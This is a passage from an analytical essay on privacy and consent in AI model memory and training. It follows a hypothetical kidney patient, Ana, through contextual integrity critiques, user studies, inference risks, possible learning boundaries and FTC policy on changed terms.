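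Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticize researchers who use the theory's terms without applying its substance. They reviewed nine earlier studies of language models and concluded that every one substituted something else for social norms, usually laws, survey answers or simple instructions to share as little as possible. Laws differ from social norms because photographing a stranger on a train can be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. A collection of individual preferences also differs from a norm, since a norm may serve the public against some individuals' preferences. None of the nine studies carried out the three-level evaluation. Most also treated privacy as preventing leaks, although the theory defines it as the appropriate flow of information, which sometimes requires sharing.

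CIMemories appeared later and is open to much of the same criticism. Its norms came from GPT-5 rather than from any community. GPT-5 wrote the labels while playing three characters from old privacy surveys, one distrustful of organisations, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so the researchers graded it against its own judgements. They defend using a model partly by citing evidence that language models agree with people about privacy or are more cautious. If GPT-5 was more cautious, people would not have objected to some of the disclosures it labelled as violations.

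The design does have two safeguards. The researchers scored a fact only when all three characters agreed about it, so a fact counted as inappropriate to share only if even the unconcerned character thought so. They also measured whether models shared necessary information, which avoided treating privacy as secrecy. It seems reasonable to trust the test on divorce case numbers and suspended licences, and to be more sceptical of small differences between models. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would settle disputed norms through deliberation among researchers, officials and industry. This would be slow, but it could also include patients like Ana.

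With training, it may also be unclear who the recipient is, because nobody reads a model's weights. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses how data such as bare GPS coordinates can seem to escape privacy norms because they appear to have no meaning. The same could be said of embeddings and weights. However, before the company can adjust any weights, it has to put Ana's conversation into a training set, where it is still readable text. The conversation has then moved from the service she was using to the people who develop models, and reviewers may read it. That flow has a sender, a recipient and a clear meaning, regardless of whether the resulting weights do.

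The objection is strongest if the process is automatic, no employee ever sees the text, and the finished model retains nothing specific about Ana. Then there is hardly any recipient, and the main change is in the transmission principle, from helping her to building a product. Some of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed would accept that change for a cause they believed in. Others might still refuse because they object to who benefits from their words, even though nobody had learned their secrets.

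## Which limits on learning can a user meaningfully consent to?

Taheri and colleagues interviewed disabled people, some of whom were willing to let a company use their conversations for research they believed in. Whether the company could rely on their consent would depend on what they understood when they gave it and whether they could withdraw it. The same is true of Ana's consent when an assistant offers to remember her kidney disease, when she rates a recipe, and when she sees an option in settings to improve the model for everyone.

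### The conditions for valid consent

As Solove explains in *Murky Consent* (2024), the GDPR requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and a person can't give it by doing nothing. Article 7 adds that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. These conditions apply only when a company relies on consent as its legal basis, as Google does for its Memory feature, but they are a good test of any setting that companies present as a choice.

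A user consents freely if they can refuse without losing something unrelated. Users who don't let an assistant keep notes lose only the memory. Users who don't let Google train on their Gemini chats also lose Personal Intelligence, even though Gemini can find a letter in their inbox without training a shared model on what it finds. Christakis recommends separating such choices, so that users can turn training off and still keep their full chat history, with the company storing it for the same period either way. OpenAI similarly ties ratings to training, because a user can't report a bad recipe with the thumbs-down button without making the whole conversation available for training.

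A request to use a user's data to improve the company's models is less specific than a request to remember her diet for future meals, because it covers models that nobody has designed yet, for uses that nobody can list.

Memory also makes it easier to inform Ana, because the application can show her the exact sentence it would save. Nobody can show her what a shared model would learn from her conversation, because that depends on the rest of the training data, including how often similar text appears in it. The company could still describe the general risks.

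Unambiguous consent requires a clear act, so a training switch that is already on when Ana opens her account does not qualify. Consent is also doubtful when software saves memories without asking, as ChatGPT did about 95 per cent of the time in the two audits, unless the user turned the feature on knowing that it works this way. Ana's thumbs-down is a clear act, but it expresses dislike of the soup rather than consent to training.

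The largest difference is in withdrawal, since Ana can delete a note but can't fully remove her conversations from a trained model. Under the GDPR, withdrawing her consent doesn't by itself make the earlier training unlawful. Ratings can be even harder to withdraw, because companies protect the user's privacy by disconnecting the rated conversation from the account, and may then be unable to find it.

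People can validly consent to things they can't undo, such as donating a kidney, but permanence raises the standard for how specific and informed their consent has to be. Doctors can tell a kidney donor what the operation involves and how earlier donors have fared, and the kidney goes to one recipient for one purpose. Consent to shared training is weakest in how specific and informed it is. A company could strengthen it by asking Ana to contribute one conversation about food, with her name and clinic removed, to a project on safer recipes for kidney patients.

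### What people think memory does

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about memory in language models, using ChatGPT's feature as the main example. The participants were between 19 and 27 and mostly had university degrees. The researchers found four views of how memory works, though they didn't report how many people held each one:

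- Memory lasts only for the current conversation.
- Memory adds the user's conversations to the model's training data.
- The system actively selects or summarises what to keep.
- The participant doesn't know.

People who hold the first view may tell an assistant more because they expect it to forget. That view was once roughly right about ChatGPT and is still right about products without memory, so some participants may simply have been out of date. The second view confuses memory with training. Participant P16 asked whether the company labelled old chats and put them into the model, and worried about data "being used for training from the very beginning". P16 was wrong about the mechanism but had reason to worry, since OpenAI may train on saved memories when the training setting is on.

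P18 had a mostly accurate understanding of ChatGPT's design, in which the system extracts important points and stores them separately, but still doubted that deleting a memory in the app would remove it from the company's database. P10 had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it, and P7, who worked in AI research, had never used the feature.

Older or less educated users may well understand less, and the researchers warn that Chinese users may also have different attitudes to privacy. Other evidence suggests confusion is common elsewhere. Christakis cites a study in which 76 per cent of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. One of the 12 Americans in the disability study learned only during the interview that assistants keep memories.

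People want some control, but not necessarily more questions. The participants in China asked for ways to approve a memory before the system stores it, set a date for its deletion, and see which memories had affected an answer. Several were most uneasy about the system's inferences, and P8 wanted it to reveal them and let users delete them. Zhang and colleagues suggest holding each proposed memory until the user accepts, edits or rejects it.

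The American interviews weaken the case for that suggestion. Four of the eight participants who discussed a control on each message for whether the assistant should remember it declined it. One said they wouldn't notice when the assistant stopped saving things, because they didn't notice when it saved them. All five who discussed a visible record of stored information liked the idea, and another participant cared only about who could get into the account. The interviewer had proposed most of these designs, and 12 people are too few to establish which is best. Still, a record that Ana can check when something goes wrong seems more useful than a question she has to answer while writing a message.

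A limit that people understand can greatly change their willingness to use an AI tool. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60 per cent of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17 per cent of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if the images went to a technology company.

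There seems to be no public figure for how many people change an assistant's training setting. Memory use is only a rough guide. In both audits of ChatGPT records, most donors had saved memories, so they had left the feature on for at least some time, but they may have wanted it or never looked at the setting. For training, the most informative comparison would be between a service that starts with the setting on and one that starts with it off. If 95 per cent of users kept the original setting in both cases, the company's choice of default would determine the setting for nearly everyone.

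### Consent as a fiction

Solove doubts that better explanations would solve this. He borrows the philosopher Heidi Hurd's description of consent as "moral magic", which can turn "a trespass into a dinner party". In his view, privacy law relies on consent that people haven't really given. American organisations usually publish a notice and treat everyone who doesn't opt out as having agreed, even though hardly anyone reads such notices. The European approach at least requires people to act, but they still can't judge what an algorithm will do with their data, and thousands of organisations ask them to decide.

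The number of requests is a weaker objection to asking for consent to each memory. ChatGPT users with saved memories had about 32 each in the first audit and 9 in the second, and few people would mind answering that many questions over several months. A system that constantly rewrites a profile would have to ask much more often. It could ask only about sensitive facts, as Claude does when it first declines to save one, and let the user review the rest later.

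His objection about understanding applies more strongly to shared training, however hard the company tries. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this difficulty the transparency paradox. A notice that includes the details that determine how a practice affects people is too complicated to follow, so a short notice leaves them out. Ana can easily read "We use your chats to improve our models," but she can't learn from it whether reviewers will see her conversation or it will go into a small fine-tuning set.

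Solove proposes treating most privacy consent as "murky" and letting it authorise only limited uses. A company that relied on such consent would have duties to obtain it appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks. If Ana clicks "accept" on a page that allows memory, training and advertising, the company could probably still use her diet to suggest recipes. But her click wouldn't excuse telling an insurer about her illness, which would be hard to reconcile with the duty of loyalty, or fine-tuning a small model on her unfiltered messages, which might be an unreasonable risk.

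Terms like "loyalty" and "unreasonable" leave much for regulators and courts to interpret, and companies could fairly complain that they wouldn't know in advance what was allowed. But the proposal fits what people can judge. Ana can decide whether she wants an assistant that remembers her diet, but she can't assess a model's risk of memorisation, so it makes sense for the law to hold the company responsible for that risk.

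### What one person's consent reveals about another

Even if Ana understood everything and refused, other people's consent could still affect her. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is the American retailer Target, which studied the purchases of women who had used its baby shower registry. It found shopping habits typical of pregnancy, then looked for the same habits among customers who had not told it they were pregnant.

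Conversations about food could support the same kind of inference. Let K mean that someone has kidney disease and R that the person asks for recipes without potatoes, tomatoes or bananas. The probability that someone who makes this request has the disease is

P(K | R) = P(R | K) P(K) / [P(R | K) P(K) + P(R | not K) P(not K)]

Suppose 1 per cent of users have kidney disease, and 30 per cent of them make such a request, compared with 0.1 per cent of other users. The numerator is 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003, and the other term in the denominator is 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099. One request therefore raises the estimated probability that a user has kidney disease from 1 per cent to 0.003 / 0.00399, or about 75 per cent. The company could have learned the rates entirely from people who described their health and agreed to let it use that information.

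Ana's refusal barely affects those rates. If 10,000 kidney patients contribute their chats, the standard error of the 30 per cent figure is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000), which is less than half a percentage point, and one more patient would make no visible difference. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that a refusal matters less the more closely the people who agree resemble a representative sample. They may not resemble one very closely. If people with embarrassing illnesses rarely agree, the company will learn less about them.

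Opting out of training still keeps Ana's words away from reviewers and out of the weights, so no model can repeat them, but it can't stop the company from guessing her illness from her requests. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), the privacy researcher Jennifer King imagines someone asking for low-sugar or heart-friendly dinners. The company classes that person as vulnerable, they start seeing medication advertisements, and the information might eventually reach an insurer. The scenario is hypothetical, but a training opt-out wouldn't prevent it. A rule against using inferred illnesses for advertising or insurance would help more, and it would still let the company use the same pattern to suggest safer meals.

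Barocas and Nissenbaum want to keep consent. They compare privacy with medical research, where an ethics board has to approve a study before anyone asks patients to sign a consent form, so the signature is one protection among several. An AI company could likewise be required to justify training on conversations about illness before asking Ana to contribute hers.

### People mentioned in someone else's chat

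Ana's sister invites her to dinner. The sister asks her AI assistant for a menu and explains that Ana has kidney disease. Ana has switched training off in her account, but her sister has left it on. Because the setting applies to an account rather than to the people mentioned in its messages, details of Ana's illness can still enter the training data. The assistant may also save a note about it that Ana will never see.

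Under the GDPR, the information is Ana's personal data if the company can identify her, and her sister can't consent for her. The regulation's exemption for private household activities covers the sister's message but not the company's use of it. Ana could ask what the company holds about her, but the company might not know that "my sister" in one account is the customer in another. Connecting the two accounts to answer her would be a further intrusion.

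Assistants can also attach a fact to the wrong person. One participant in the disability study used a sibling's paid account, where a single memory could easily mix up the two people's disabilities.

The company can reduce these problems without banning people from mentioning their relatives. The assistant could save "sometimes cooks low-potassium meals for a guest", which is all the sister needs for the next dinner. Before training, the company could remove details about other people, even when the account holder has agreed. Software will miss some of these details, and removing them will make some conversations less useful for training. The company should accept that loss because nobody has asked the people concerned.

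### Defaults, controls and prohibition

Forbidding some kinds of learning would avoid relying on unreliable consent, but Solove rejects a general ban because it would let officials decide when people may share their own data. Some people gladly trade that data for discounts or free services. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), a report from a Washington technology think tank, argues on more practical grounds that people get annoyed when a system forgets their preferences and that an assistant's appeal lies largely in continuity. It recommends letting people see significant data practices, delete memories, move their profiles to other services and opt out "when appropriate", while regulators concentrate on demonstrable harm.

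This argument is persuasive for memory. A ban would take away something most of the disabled participants valued. Ana can also correct most mistakes in a saved note.

ITIF's own history of personalisation shows why the argument needs a limit. Lou Montulli, an engineer at Netscape, developed cookies in 1994 so that online shops could remember what was in a customer's cart. Companies soon also used them to track people for advertising. Customers who liked having their carts remembered had not agreed to the tracking, just as people who like an assistant's memory have not agreed to every use of what it stores.

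Stanford HAI reports that King's team recommends requiring opt-in consent for training and filtering personal information out of chats by default. The best argument for opt-in is that wrongly training on someone's chats is harder to reverse than wrongly leaving them out. If training is off by default, a user who would have agreed can turn it on later, and the company has lost some data. Turning training off later can't reliably undo what existing models have learned from a user who would have refused.

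Opt-in has drawbacks for users as well as companies. If few kidney patients opt in, models may give all kidney patients worse advice. A company could respond by explaining a specific project and asking for help with it, or by paying people to take part. It shouldn't rely on telling users to keep sensitive matters to themselves. Christakis, citing the European Data Protection Board, argues that such warnings risk shifting responsibility onto users while the product still invites them to confide.

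### Boundaries people could agree to

A company could offer Ana several limits on what it learns. Some limits concern who benefits from the learning and others concern what the company may keep, so the company could combine them.

| Boundary | What Ana has to understand | What the company has to enforce | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| This conversation only | The assistant will forget, though safety logs may remain for a while | Nothing enters memory, search or training | She explains her diet every time |
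| This project | Which project she is in | Separate memories and separate searches | Her diet is missing when she plans a trip in another project |
| This user | Any of her chats may affect any other | No use in shared models, tests or other accounts | Little for her; the shared product may improve more slowly |
| All users | Later models may learn from her, and she can't fully withdraw | Filtering, records of who agreed, exclusion from later runs | Little, and others may benefit |
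| Style but not facts | A preference can reveal a fact | Software that can tell them apart | Worse advice where her illness matters |
| Raw text and everything derived from it | Summaries and inferences count too | A link from each message to whatever the software makes from it | Fewer examples for improving the product |
| The same limit under any method | Who may benefit and what she can undo | Equal control over notes, embeddings and adapters | New methods may take longer to introduce |

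The single-conversation limit is the easiest to understand, and it matches what people expect if they believe assistants forget. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues suggest starting new conversations without memory, so that users have to choose a memory "workspace" before the assistant draws on it. People who depend on continuity would then need a way to switch memory on once and leave it on.

A project boundary takes more attention, because Ana has to put each conversation in the right place. One participant in the disability study, who already separated business from personal use by hand, thought the effort worthwhile. They would rather explain something again than untangle two parts of their life that the assistant had combined. The company can keep projects apart fairly easily if it stores their data separately. A single store with labels is less dependable, since the model may read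 everything in it.

Software can have trouble separating style from facts. "Likes short recipes with metric weights" is safely about style, but anyone who knows about kidney diets could read "Never wants potatoes, tomatoes or bananas" and guess that the user has kidney disease. Storing needs instead of diagnoses may work better. When Taheri and colleagues asked people whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the 12 first described an instruction, such as avoiding unnecessary punctuation for a screen reader. Ana could similarly let the assistant keep "low potassium" without the name of her disease.

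Some participants named their diagnosis because they expected the assistant to take into account what followed from it. An assistant that has only Ana's potassium restriction could help with dinner, but if she asked about painkillers, it would have no reason to warn her that ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease. She can reasonably accept that limitation in a cooking project and refuse it in one about her health.

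A limit that covers only raw text is easy for the company to enforce but gives Ana little protection, as with the clinic's letter. Extending it to derived data comes much closer to what she would assume the promise meant. To keep that promise, the company has to record which summaries, embeddings and training examples came from each message. The limit could exclude counts that no longer relate to any individual, such as the number of people who asked about soup.

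The last row deals with changes in technology. Suppose Ana agrees to a readable note about her diet, and two years later the company replaces its notes with adapters. She agreed to something she could read and correct, and she can't do either with an adapter, even if the company keeps its promise to use the information only for her. A better promise would be that the company will use the information only for her, and that she can see, correct and delete it in whatever form the company keeps it. Ana wouldn't need to know what an adapter is, and the company could still use one if it rebuilt the adapter from a readable note after each correction.

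### When the terms change later

Companies can also change the terms after Ana has spoken. The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (February 2024) warned businesses against doing this quietly. According to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the agency's examples included a company that starts using customers' data for AI training and informs them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. That may be unfair or deceptive, and American consumer law forbids both. The agency also cited a case from two decades earlier, in which it charged Gateway Learning, the company behind the reading course Hooked on Phonics, with changing its privacy policy without notice or consent so that it could share customers' data.

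The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) states the rule more firmly than the FTC, which says "may be". The firm says a company needs people's active consent before it applies a material change to data it already holds. It calls going ahead without consent unfair, and breaking a promise to announce such changes deceptive. On this reading, if Ana wrote about her kidneys under terms that ruled out training, the company would need her consent before training on that conversation. It could more easily announce new terms for what she writes later.

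Common Dreams, citing Wired, reported that the FTC removed four years of business guidance from its website in March 2025. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reported that at least three posts about AI by the former chair's staff were also gone. The warning about quiet changes apparently survived, since it was on the FTC's site in May 2026. Removing it wouldn't have changed the law, because a blog post only explains how the agency reads a statute.

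Enforcement is a better guide to the current position. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the FTC has narrowed its approach to AI but still pursues deception. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the FTC to review earlier cases that might burden innovation. That December the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, a writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews, because the possibility of misuse wasn't enough to make the tool illegal.

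The FTC "enforces the privacy promises that companies make," said an official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). In March 2026 the agency settled with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match, which it had accused of giving an outside company access to millions of users' data against OkCupid's own policy. The settlement included no financial penalty. The outside company was Clarifai, a facial recognition company that the FTC didn't accuse of wrongdoing. OkCupid gave it users' photographs in 2014. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai deleted the photographs and the models it had trained on them.

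That case concerned a company that broke its existing terms, so it doesn't show how the present FTC would treat one that rewrote them. A proposed statement from July 2026 gives some indication. It covers AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers, and DiResta reports that a company can't cure that deception with a disclosure buried in its terms of service. The same reasoning would count against a buried notice about training. It seems that American companies can still get into trouble for breaking a promise about training, and probably for quietly withdrawing one, although the recent cases don't test a quiet change that opens old chats to AI training.

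This protection also depends on what the company originally promised. If its terms already let it use conversations to improve its services, it can start training on Ana's old chats without changing those terms.
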